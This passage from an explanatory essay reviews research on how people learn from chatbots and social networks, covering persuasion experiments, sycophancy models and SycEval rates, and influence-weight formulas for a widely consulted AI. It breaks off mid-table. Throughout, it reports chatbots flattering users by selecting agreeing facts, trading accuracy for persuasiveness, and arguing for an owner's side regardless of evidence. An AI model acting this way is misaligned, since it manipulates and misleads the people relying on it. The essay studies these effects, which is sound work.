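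Esther Boissin and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with 955 people and told some of them that they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell by a similar amount whether people thought they were talking to a human or an AI. This suggests that the arguments were persuasive and that people weren't simply deferring to a machine. Few human experts have the time or detailed knowledge to answer each believer's particular reasons, but a chatbot can do so for millions of people.

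### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot given different instructions can use the same skill to argue for any position. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes chatbots persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale. Most then talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people's opinions by about nine points, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. In a follow-up with people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36–42% of the effect remained a month later.

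Supplying a lot of information persuaded people most. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

The researchers also used an AI fact-checker, which they had compared with professional fact-checkers, to rate 466,769 claims from the conversations. It rated 81% of them accurate. They concluded that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The table shows this conclusion alongside several of their comparisons.

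| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | From 78% to 62% for a 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| Picking the replies that a second model predicts will persuade (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 percentage points |
| Using the 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 percentage points |
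| Training the model on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, which chance could explain | +4.9 percentage points |
| Using ten times the computing power in initial training, with the same later training | +1.8 | Larger models were more accurate |

The first three rows support the conclusion, though OpenAI may have changed many things between the two versions of GPT-4o. The last row shows that persuasion and accuracy can rise together, so the trade-off comes from particular methods and doesn't always occur.

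Falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people either. In one test, the researchers told a model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. But the test was weak, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims didn't make the models more persuasive once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that a model makes more mistakes when it has to produce many claims.

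In the conditions designed for maximum persuasion, models made an average of 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. Listeners in the maximum-persuasion conditions therefore heard about three times as many accurate claims as the overall average (15.5 instead of 4.7), but about seven times as many inaccurate ones (6.6 instead of 0.9).

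Luettgau and colleagues seem to contradict this, because instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic made no measurable difference to their participants' beliefs. But their persuasive chatbot argued for a side chosen at random. If it moved some people towards the truth and others away from it, the average would hide both effects. Luettgau and colleagues also asked about factual statements, while Hackenburg and colleagues asked for opinions on policy, most of which have no correct answer.

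Chatbots can also change what people do without a matching change in what they think. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, signing rose by 19.7 percentage points. Telling the chatbots to use information was among the most effective instructions for changing opinions and the least effective for getting signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, so anyone who took the number of signatures as evidence for the cause would be misled.

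### Who sets the goal

A chatbot's effect on people's beliefs can depend heavily on its instructions. In a 2026 study, Costello and another group of colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. A version without the usual safeguards increased belief in the theories about as effectively as it reduced it, and the standard version had similar effects. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

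An argument is evidence about the world only if the speaker would have argued differently had the facts been different. Suppose an honest chatbot supports the correct side 90% of the time. A reader who thinks a new treatment is equally likely to work or not, and then sees the chatbot support it, should be 90% sure that it works. But suppose the manufacturer controls half of the chatbots people use and has them support the treatment regardless of the evidence, and readers can't tell which chatbots it controls. A reader will then see support for the treatment 95% of the time if it works and 55% of the time if it doesn't, so a reader who sees support should be only 63% sure that it works.

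Fact-checking would only partly solve this problem, because a manufacturer can choose true claims that all support the same conclusion. Requiring accuracy makes it harder to argue for a false conclusion, since there are usually fewer good facts to support one. But readers also need to know who instructed the chatbot and what the instructions were.

### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Readers who can't judge a chatbot's answer can still decline to form a view. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, that tested whether they do. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that people rarely write about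 online, so the language model they used was nearly always wrong.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and those who could ask the AI declined 6% of the time. A replication found 44% and 3%. In the next three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the results of the fourth experiment, which reminded these participants of the payments before every question.

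| | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% | 32% | 76% |

Access to the AI more than doubled the share of wrong answers among unpaid participants. They gave wrong answers where they would otherwise have answered correctly or said "I don't know". Access also raised their confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

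The payments helped somewhat. People asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, gave more right answers and declined to answer more often. Yet under the payment rule, the people with AI in the last column would have lost about 36 cents on average. They could have avoided any loss by declining every question.

In the final experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as an AI search summary does. The share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1% without payment and from 39% to 7% with payment.

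These results don't show that people are generally worse off with a chatbot, because the questions were film trivia chosen to make the AI fail. Participants may also have had good experience of chatbots on other subjects, and under this payment rule, if the advice is right more than half the time, following it is better than declining. The experiments do show that people rarely recognise when a chatbot is wrong. In the experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, too, people without feedback were no less likely to be persuaded by an assistant that was always wrong.

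Someone who repeats a chatbot's mistake instead of saying "I don't know" can also mislead other people, because the mistake adds what looks like an independent opinion to the network's evidence. If people give more weight to confident speakers, they will give that opinion more weight than they would have given the speaker's own guess.

### Learning how reliable a chatbot is

People might learn when to trust a chatbot by comparing experiences. *How trust networks shape students' opinions* (Bu, Melatos and Evans, 2025) simulates a class of students working out how good an AI tool is. Some students have the tool do every assignment, and the others do their own work. After each assignment, the students who used the tool use their grade to update their estimate of its quality. All the students then shift their opinions towards those of classmates they trust and away from those of classmates they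 distrust.

If all the students trust each other, they all learn the tool's true quality, even those who never use it. This is much like averaging with fresh signals, where a few people's observations can inform everyone. But a single student who holds a wrong opinion and never changes it can keep the others wavering indefinitely between that opinion and the truth. If everyone distrusts everyone else, opinions settle, but only a minority of students are right.

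Users of real chatbots have a harder task than the students in the model, who get a grade for every assignment. Someone who asks a chatbot about a foreign election may never find out whether the answer was right. The tool in the model also has a single level of quality, while real chatbots are much more reliable on some questions than on others. People who have learned to trust GPT-5 on ordinary news questions, where it was right 85% of the time, would be badly misled if they trusted it as much on questions that contain a mistake.

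### When a chatbot informs a whole population

A chatbot that is right 95% of the time gives a strong signal to everyone who asks. Someone who starts at even odds should move to 19 to 1 after reading its answer. A doctor in the cascade example, whose signals each only double the odds, would need more than four favourable signals in a row to become as confident. A large group that pooled its evidence would still do much better than the chatbot.

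Whether the population as a whole gains from the chatbot depends on several conditions.

1. **It has to be more accurate than the process it replaces.** In the cascade example, later doctors gained from a published verdict only if it was right more than 80% of the time. The best chatbots in the February audit were above that level on multiple-choice questions about English-language news, and all four that faced questions with mistakes in them were below it.
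2. **Its answer has to depend on the evidence.** A chatbot that argues for its owner's position whatever the facts can be fluent and well informed without telling people which side is right.
3. **It has to bring people evidence they don't already have.** A summary of a new drug trial does this. A summary of what its readers have been telling each other doesn't, and they may mistake it for independent confirmation.
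4. **People have to keep sharing what they observe.** After a 95% reliable answer, no single doctor's patients could reasonably change her mind, so all the doctors make the same choice whether the chatbot is right or wrong. In the one case in 20 where it is wrong, correcting it takes the equivalent of five contrary signals. If doctors publish how their patients fared, those signals can accumulate. If they see only how many colleagues adopted the treatment, the error can last indefinitely.

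## Do people know how their evidence was selected and what it means?

Selected evidence does little harm to a reader who knows the selection rule. In the earlier feed example, 60% of posts correctly say that a treatment works, but the ranker is three times as likely to show each of the others. A reader who sees 30 posts therefore gets about 10 for the treatment and 20 against it. If she starts at even odds and treats the feed as a fair sample, each post shifts her odds by a factor of 1.5 towards its claim, and she ends up 98% sure that the treatment doesn't work.

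Another reader knows about the factor of three. She works out that a third of the posts she sees should be favourable if the treatment works, and only 18% if it doesn't (40 out of 40 + 3 × 60). A favourable post therefore multiplies her odds that the treatment works by 1.83, and an unfavourable one multiplies them by 0.81. The same 30 posts leave her 88% sure that it works. A fair sample of 30 would have made her 92% sure, so she lost only a little information through the selection.

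The first reader calculates correctly but interprets her evidence using a wrong model of how it arose or what it implies, a mistake economists call misspecification. Few people know the exact selection rule, so it matters how large an error they can make and still learn the truth.

### Small errors about other people

When people learn directly from the world, their beliefs settle on whichever answer best predicts what they observe, as Berk showed in 1966. If their model is slightly wrong, that answer is still close to the truth.

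People who learn from each other may have no such protection. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, study people who each get one private signal and then only observe others' choices, which depend on tastes as well as beliefs. People learn the truth if they all know how tastes vary, but an arbitrarily small mistake about tastes can make the whole population certain of one particular answer, whatever the truth is.

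A simplified version shows how. Suppose a product's quality lies between −1 and 1, and people buy it if their estimate of its quality plus their personal taste for it is above zero. Tastes follow a bell curve centred on zero, and everyone thinks tastes vary 1% less than they do. If people put the quality at 0.5, a certain share buy. An observer who underestimates the variety of tastes would expect that share at a quality of 0.495, so she adopts that estimate. The next round of purchases reflects this lower estimate, and observers lower it by another 1%. After 100 rounds the estimate is 0.18, and after 500 it is almost zero. In the full model people also use everything they saw earlier, but they still end up certain that the product is exactly average.

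The error accumulates because nobody gets new evidence about the product. Its quality affects purchases only through what buyers already believe. People can tolerate some error when there are only a few possible answers, but the amount they can tolerate shrinks towards zero as the number of answers grows. A population may therefore learn whether a product is safe enough even when it could not learn exactly how safe it is.

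Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, reach the more reassuring result that people with approximately correct models learn the truth. They assume that there are two possible answers and that some choices always carry information about the truth, for instance because some people rely only on their own evidence.

Larger errors can still prevent people from learning the truth. In one of Bohren and Hauser's examples, everyone unknowingly slants their own evidence towards the same side, as partisans might. Suppose that side is wrong, half the population chooses from its own evidence alone, and the other half also watches earlier choices. The watchers expect the people who rely on their own evidence to be right 75% of the time. By Bohren and Hauser's formula, the watchers still learn the truth if the slant leaves those people right more than about 53% of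 the time. Between 47% and 53%, the watchers' beliefs swing back and forth forever. Below 47%, they become certain of the wrong answer. When people have different wrong models, they can also become certain of opposite answers after watching the same choices.

Two people can disagree indefinitely without either making a mistake. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, consider two people who see the same endless stream of signals but are slightly unsure what the signals mean. Suppose both expect 60% of reports about a treatment to be favourable if it works and 40% if it doesn't, but the actual figure is 75%. One thinks a figure that high is twice as likely if the treatment works, while the other thinks it is twice as likely if the treatment fails, perhaps because the manufacturer would then be planting reports. If both start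 from even odds, the first ends up believing there is a 67% chance that the treatment works, and the second a 33% chance. More reports won't bring them closer, because they already agree on the proportion and disagree only about what it means.

The paper proves the stronger result that even arbitrarily small uncertainty can leave each person almost certain of learning the truth, yet also almost certain that the two of them will end up disagreeing, because each expects the other to misread the evidence. Their beliefs may stay close for a long time before they diverge. Agreement survives if people treat very surprising meanings of the evidence as extremely unlikely, as under a bell curve, but can fail if they give those meanings more probability. The survey *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) works through a version in which two people treat unexpected records as uninformative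 and never agree, whatever they observe.

### A chatbot that agrees with its user

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to support what the user already believes, can create a much larger error than these. Suppose a user starts at even odds on whether a treatment works and takes each reply as impartial evidence favoring one side by 60 to 40. Each reply that supports her hunch then multiplies her odds by 1.5. If the chatbot always agrees with her, ten replies raise her odds to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which makes her 98% sure. She would become just as sure if her hunch were wrong, because the replies depend only on what she believes.

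Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modeled such conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), after reports of users who became convinced of outlandish ideas. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases. One user, Allan Brooks, came to believe he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Case reports can't establish how common such delusions are or whether the chatbot's agreement caused them, but the model can show whether agreement alone would be enough to cause them.

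Each round of the model has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 70% sure of an answer, she voices it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws two facts. Each favours the true answer with probability 60%.
3. With probability π, the chatbot sends the reply that best supports the opinion she has just voiced. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

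The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of π and counted the users who at any point became 99% sure of the false answer. Even when π was 10%, this happened significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. The table gives the shares that the same rules imply for conversations with no limit on length.

| How often the chatbot chooses its reply to please | If it can invent facts | If it reports only true facts |
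|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half the time | 31% | 6% |
| Always | 50% | 15% |

Limiting the chatbot to true facts helps a great deal but doesn't solve the problem. When a user states the false answer, an impartial chatbot supports it 40% of the time. A truthful chatbot that always tries to please supports it 64% of the time, because there is a 64% chance that at least one of its two facts supports that answer (1 − 0.6²). The user treats these facts as a fair sample and becomes more confident in the false answer.

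A user who is already convinced of the false answer will drift back towards the truth only if most of what she hears contradicts her. This no longer happens when more than 17% of the chatbot's replies are chosen to please her if it can invent facts, or more than 42% if it can't. Above those levels, her belief can settle on either the true answer or the false one. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a follow-up to this work, describes a similar pair of stable states. A chatbot that invents facts at random also misleads some users, but fewer, because its errors don't depend on their opinions.

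### A user who suspects flattery

Chandra and colleagues also model a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. She first treats every value of π as equally likely, then learns about π and the treatment together. This makes her much safer. Averaged over all levels of sycophancy, she becomes 99% sure of the false answer in at most one conversation in 99. The same limit holds for anyone whose model is right on average.

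When the chatbot can invent facts, her risk of delusion is significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot for values of π from 10% to 50%. At higher values she notices the flattery and stops trusting the replies. This protects her from delusion but leaves her belief near 50%, so she learns very little. A chatbot limited to true facts is more likely to deceive her than one that can invent facts, which the researchers suspect is because selected truths are harder to detect than inventions.

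Her trouble is that she doesn't know how often the chatbot tries to please her. If she knew that a truthful chatbot always tried to please her, she would learn faster from it than from an impartial one. A reply that contradicted her would mean that neither fact supported her, so it would count as two facts and shift her odds by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25. A reply that agreed with her would shift them by a factor of only 0.84/0.64, or about 1.31. A general warning that chatbots flatter people is much less useful, because users can't work out from it how much to discount what they read.

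Even when people fully know the rule that selects their evidence, whoever sets the rule can limit what they learn. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow illustrated this in 2011 with a judge and a prosecutor. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. This incriminates 60% of all defendants. Half of those incriminated are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them. She knows exactly how the investigation works and her beliefs are accurate, but she can find out only as much as the prosecutor's design allows.

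Real users fall well short of this ideal. Brooks came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but continued to spiral, as did Eugene Torres, an accountant who believed he was trapped in a false universe. In several experiments that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it.

### Looking for a hidden rule

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) analyse a chatbot that draws its examples entirely from the user's hypothesis. If a user says a treatment works, the chatbot produces the evidence one would expect if it did. They prove that a population of trusting users makes no progress toward the truth on average.

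Suppose 100 people are each 70% sure that a treatment works. About 70 of them voice that view and get a favourable example 60% of the time. The other 30 voice the opposite view and get one 40% of the time. The 54 people who see a favourable example become 78% sure that the treatment works, and the 46 who see an unfavourable one become 61% sure. Their average confidence is still 70%. As the conversations continue, each person becomes more certain, until about 70 are sure that the treatment works and 30 are sure that it doesn't, a split that depends only on their starting belief.

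Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds they stated a hypothesis and how sure they were of it, and between rounds a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which rules it out. The groups differed in how the chatbot chose its sequences.

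| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default chatbot found the rule one-fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, and they became more confident. In another group, the chatbot was told to praise participants but not which sequences to choose, and 11.8% found the rule. Chance could explain the difference between this group and the default group, so there is no sign that flattering language made matters worse. The chatbot's choice of sequences mattered more. Those sequences generally fitted the true rule, so the experiment was close to a test of a sycophant that reports only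 facts.

The experiment doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was trying to please anyone. In a guessing game, a chatbot may treat a stated guess as a request for an example that fits it. The puzzle was also abstract, and participants had little at stake. In the group that saw random sequences, 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group that saw confirming ones, so the comparison of confidence is less certain than the comparison of discoveries.

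Evidence on real beliefs is mixed. According to Batista and Griffiths, Steve Rathje and colleagues found in 2025 that brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and that people rated its answers as better. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues had no measurable effect. However, those participants had set out to research a topic and may have pushed for facts more than someone with a pet theory would.

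### How sycophantic are chatbots in use?

Researchers measure several behaviours under this name. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tests how often a model drops a correct answer when the user objects, how often it adopts the user's opinion on matters such as politics, and whether it protects the user's self-image excessively. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews other tests that record how soon a model gives way under repeated pressure.

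The most cited figure comes from SycEval, a 2025 test in which Aaron Fanous and colleagues disputed models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. The models gave way in 58.2% of cases, but they abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. In about three quarters of the concessions, they corrected a mistake. Chandra and colleagues take this test as a rough sign that π, how often a chatbot selects facts to please the user, is between 50% and 70% in leading models. The rate of harmful concessions is much lower, and neither rate measures π.

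Other results vary with the method. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, reports that Philippe Laban and colleagues found that asking only "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models. In a 2025 study that Batista and Griffiths cite, users told models which wrong answer they believed, and models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. The audit notes that SycEval varies the timing and strength of the objection together, and that other work found large differences depending on whether users ask a question or assert something. Published rates are therefore hard to compare, especially across years.

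Developers can increase or reduce this behaviour. Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic, according to the title of an April 2026 *Nature* paper cited in *Pander Score* (2026). In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to excessively discouraging replies. People learn as little from a chatbot that dismisses every idea as from one that praises every idea.

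Researchers could run a test closer to the models by asking a chatbot the same factual question many times, with half the users saying they believe one answer and half saying they believe the other. They would then compare the facts that each half received. If the user's view did not affect which facts the chatbot selected, π would be zero, regardless of how polite the chatbot was.

### When people share readings of the evidence

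Even people who see a fair sample need to know what it implies, and they often learn this from others. *Contagious Misinterpretations* (Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides, 2026) models a population with two networks. People use the belief network to share how likely they think each hypothesis is, and the interpretation network to share what they would expect to observe if each hypothesis were true. For example, someone might adopt a commentator's idea of what an effective vaccine should achieve but trust her doctor on whether a particular vaccine works.

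In each round, people average the interpretations they hear, average the beliefs they hear, and then update on a fresh observation of their own. (Both averages are geometric, so people multiply probabilities together instead of adding them.) In the long run everyone adopts the same interpretation, l\*, which is closest to the initial views of the most influential people in the interpretation network. Let f̄ be the average of everyone's data, weighted by their influence in the belief network. Everyone then becomes certain of the hypothesis θ with the smallest value of

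D(θ) = Σₛ f̄(s) log [f̄(s) / l\*(s | θ)],

where s runs over the possible observations. D measures how badly the shared interpretation of θ predicts the pooled data. The best-fitting hypothesis wins even if it fits poorly, unless two of them tie for first place.

The vaccine example has two communities, each with 70% of people vaccinated. In one version, 40% of severe cases in both communities are among the vaccinated. If the vaccine did nothing, the figure would be 70%, but the vaccine prevents about 71% of severe disease. The communities have different expectations.

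| | Expected share of severe cases among the vaccinated if the vaccine works | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate community | 30% | 70% |
| Demanding community | 5% | 80% |

Of ten typical severe cases, four are vaccinated and six are not. The moderate community treats these cases as 5.4 to 1 evidence that the vaccine works. The demanding community counts each vaccinated case as 16 to 1 against the vaccine and each unvaccinated case as only 4.75 to 1 in favour, so it treats the same ten cases as 5.7 to 1 evidence that the vaccine doesn't work. In effect, the moderate community accepts the vaccine if fewer than 50% of severe cases are vaccinated, and the demanding community accepts it only if fewer than 36% are. The true figure is 40%, so the moderate community accepts the vaccine and the demanding community rejects it.

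What happens when they talk depends on who has influence in each network.

| 90% of influence over beliefs | 90% of influence over interpretations | If they share only beliefs | If they also share interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding community | Moderate community | Both reject the vaccine | The cutoff settles at 48%, and both accept it |
| Moderate community | Demanding community | Both accept the vaccine | The cutoff settles at 37%, and both reject it |

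In the first row, sharing interpretations corrects the population's beliefs because a sound interpretation spreads to people who were misreading their own data. In the second row, it misleads people who had been right. Since both communities see the same data here, influence over beliefs stops mattering once they share interpretations.

Sharing interpretations can also do harm when everyone starts out reading their own data correctly. Suppose 50% of severe cases are among the vaccinated in one community and 5% in another, because the vaccine works less well in the first, and each community expects the figure it sees. If they share only beliefs, both correctly accept the vaccine. Suppose they also share interpretations, and the 5% community has 90% of the influence over interpretations while the 50% community has 90% of the influence over beliefs. The shared cutoff for rejecting the vaccine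 becomes about 38% and the pooled figure is 45.5%, so both reject a vaccine that works in both places. When everyone already reads their own data correctly, sharing interpretations never improves on sharing beliefs alone, and it can do harm unless they all see the same kind of data.

A quick consensus also doesn't show that the shared interpretation is sound. In a version where the vaccine works in only one of the two communities, a population that shares interpretations rejects the vaccine about ten times as fast as it would have accepted it without sharing them. The speed depends on how much better one hypothesis fits the evidence than the other under the shared interpretation.

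Bad interpretations probably last longer in the model than they would in reality, because people in the model change them only through conversation. Someone who expects near-perfect protection may lower that standard after seeing hospital figures for a year. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides leave this kind of learning for later work, and they don't fit the example to real data.

They also don't discuss chatbots, so any application to them is an inference. People ask chatbots what a statistic means as well as whether a claim is true, so a popular chatbot could strongly influence how people interpret evidence, even if they distrust its conclusions. If it explained that 40% is a low figure where 70% of people have had the vaccine, it might help many readers avoid a common mistake. If it treated every vaccinated patient in hospital as a failure of the vaccine, it could mislead the same readers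 without misreporting any cases. Researchers who asked only whether people believe the vaccine works would miss the cause in both cases. They would also need to ask what hospital figures people would expect if the vaccine did work.

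## Does any one source carry too much weight?

In the vaccine example, the community with most of the influence over interpretations determined what everyone came to believe, even when it read the evidence badly. Ordinary beliefs carry the same risk, because a population can gather plenty of evidence and read it correctly, yet still end up wrong if one source has too much weight. For people who learn by repeated averaging, theorists have worked out exactly how much weight one source can have before this happens.

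### When a large crowd gets it right

In DeGroot updating, the consensus is a weighted average of everyone's starting beliefs, and a person's influence weight is the weight their starting belief gets. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) shows that, as the population grows, this consensus approaches the truth if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero. The result assumes that people's starting errors are independent and average zero, and that nobody starts out almost perfectly informed.

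The proof is short. If everyone's starting belief has error variance σ², the variance of the consensus is

σ² × (π₁² + … + πₙ²).

Because the weights add up to 1, the sum of their squares is between the square of the largest weight and the largest weight itself. If the largest weight is 1%, the typical error of the consensus is between a hundredth and a tenth of one person's. If the largest weight stays at 1%, the error can't fall below a hundredth of one person's, however many people join.

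In general, the weights are the solution to the equations πⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢ wᵢⱼ. When all links are mutual and people divide their attention equally among their neighbours, a person's influence is their number of links divided by the total for everyone. Suppose each of a million people has ten friends and also exchanges views with one celebrity. She has a million links and the others have 11 each, which makes 12 million in total. Her influence is therefore 1/12, while each other person's is less than one in a million. In a population of a billion, hers would still be about 1/12.

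This society fails the theorem's test, but not badly, because the celebrity listens to everyone who listens to her. Its consensus is as accurate as the plain average of 144 (12²) independent people's guesses, far better than one person's guess but far worse than a million people could do.

### The royal family

A small group can do more harm when people learn by trying options and watching others' results. *Learning from neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998) gives the example of a "royal family", a few people whom everyone watches. If the royal family has bad luck with the better option, everyone may give up on it.

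Suppose an old treatment helps 50% of patients, and a new one helps either 60% or 40%. A million doctors initially put the odds at 2 to 1 that the new treatment is better, so each tries it on one patient. Each doctor sees her own result, those of two neighbours, and those of five famous doctors. Each success she sees multiplies her odds by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

Suppose the new treatment really is better, but it fails for all five famous doctors, which has a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Those failures cut everyone's odds that the new treatment is better to 0.26 to 1. Even a doctor who saw three successes among herself and her neighbours has odds of only 0.89 to 1, so every doctor returns to the old treatment. The new treatment has just helped about 600,000 patients, but no doctor knows of more than three of them, and because nobody uses it again, the doctors never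 learn that it is better.

Without the famous doctors, only doctors who saw three failures (about 6%) would have stopped, and the rest would have carried on and produced more evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Bala and Goyal identified "local independence" as a property that greatly helps a society learn. Roughly, it means that some groups of people draw on sources that don't overlap. If every doctor read the same AI summary of a few early cases, that summary would have the same effect as the royal family.

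*Learning in Networks* tested a network of this kind in the laboratory. Participants received a private signal, made a guess, saw their neighbours' guesses and guessed again. Of the three large networks tested, the one with a royal family was the most likely to hold on to a wrong consensus, and the one made up of separate communities was the most likely to stay divided. Both results fit DeGroot updating.

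A group needs much less power to mislead people who average others' opinions than to mislead rational people. In the sequential model with rational people, a group blocks learning only if many later people have nobody else to watch. Golub and Jackson show that when people average, a fixed group prevents full accuracy if everyone gives it some minimum share of attention, directly or indirectly.

### An AI that everyone consults

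A popular chatbot gets attention from nearly everyone. Suppose each person gives weight b to its answer in every round and divides the rest evenly among the population. The AI keeps a share r of its previous answer and takes the remainder from the population's average view, an arrangement that creates further problems of its own. If w is the AI's influence weight, the equation for influence gives w = rw + b(1 − w), so

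w = b / (1 − r + b).

The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula.

| Weight people give the AI (b) | AI keeps none of its past answer | Keeps 50% | Keeps 90% | Keeps 99% | Keeps all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 9% | 17% | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| 30% | 23% | 38% | 75% | 97% | 100% |

With b at 10% and r at 90%, the AI's starting view has half the weight in the final consensus. Suppose a treatment shortens an illness by 4 days, the population's average estimate is 4, and the AI starts at 8. After one round, the population has moved to 4.4 and the AI to 7.6. The gap shrinks by a fifth each round, and both settle at 6. The AI has this much influence because people give its view a tenth of the weight in every round, not just once, and it moves towards them no faster than they move towards it.

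That was a loss, because the crowd was right. The AI helps if it starts out better informed than the crowd, or only slightly less informed. If the AI's errors are independent of the errors in the crowd's average, the consensus has an expected squared error of w²A + (1 − w)²C, where w is the AI's weight in the consensus, and A and C are the expected squared errors of the AI and the crowd's average. At w = 1/2, the AI improves the consensus as long as A is less than three times C.

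The comparison is with the whole crowd's average, which is a demanding standard. If a thousand people each have a typical error of 4 days and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 0.13 days. An AI with half the influence would help only if its typical error were below 0.22 days, which would make it about 18 times as accurate as one person. But if the whole crowd has read the same misleading report and is 2 days off, an AI with a typical error of 3 days would help, provided it hadn't relied on that report.

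Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks*, prove that a group's error is smallest when each member's influence is proportional to their accuracy (one divided by the variance of their error). In the earlier example, the doctor who had treated four times as many patients as either of her two colleagues should therefore have two thirds of the influence. The group's squared error is 50% above the minimum whether she has too little influence (an equal third) or too much (all of it).

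This may help explain why experiments on social influence disagree. Lorenz and colleagues found that influence made estimates more alike but no more accurate, while Becker and colleagues, whom Tian and colleagues cite, found that it made groups more accurate. In the theory, influence helps if the more accurate people are less willing to change their minds, at least when everyone is equally central in the network. If experts defer to a chatbot as readily as novices do, the group loses that advantage.

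*(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (Eger, 2018) drops the theorem's assumption that errors average zero. If people with 30% of the total influence start 2 days too high on average, and everyone else is right on average, the consensus will be 0.6 days too high, even in a vast population. In Eger's model, people learn the truth after each topic and give more weight to those who came close to it. Biased people generally still keep some influence, because they are sometimes close too.

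On new subjects, most people have no starting belief. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) analyses a version of DeGroot updating for this case. In this version, the views of informed people spread to the uninformed people nearest to them in the network. A network that passes the theorem's test can still lose much of the evidence this way. Suppose 1% of people know something about a new virus and everyone has ten friends. About 90% of people have no informed friend (0.99¹⁰). If they all ask the same chatbot, its answer becomes their starting view, and it will have far more influence than one would expect from the weight b.

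### Several chatbots, the same mistakes

People can consult more than one chatbot, which would spread the influence over several sources. How much this helps depends on whether the chatbots make the same mistakes. If n sources are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation c, the variance of their average error is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)c].

If n sources have equal error variance and the errors of any two have correlation c, their average has the same variance as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent sources. At c = 0.2, ten sources are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. Adding more sources can never raise this above five, because the limit is 1/c.

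Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this correlation in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by having language models pick the better of two replies to a prompt, using a benchmark that recorded the right choice. The table shows their results on 400 pairs of replies. The open models are small models that anyone can download.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one model | Error correlation | Independent models it is worth | Majority vote right |
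|---|---|---|---|---|
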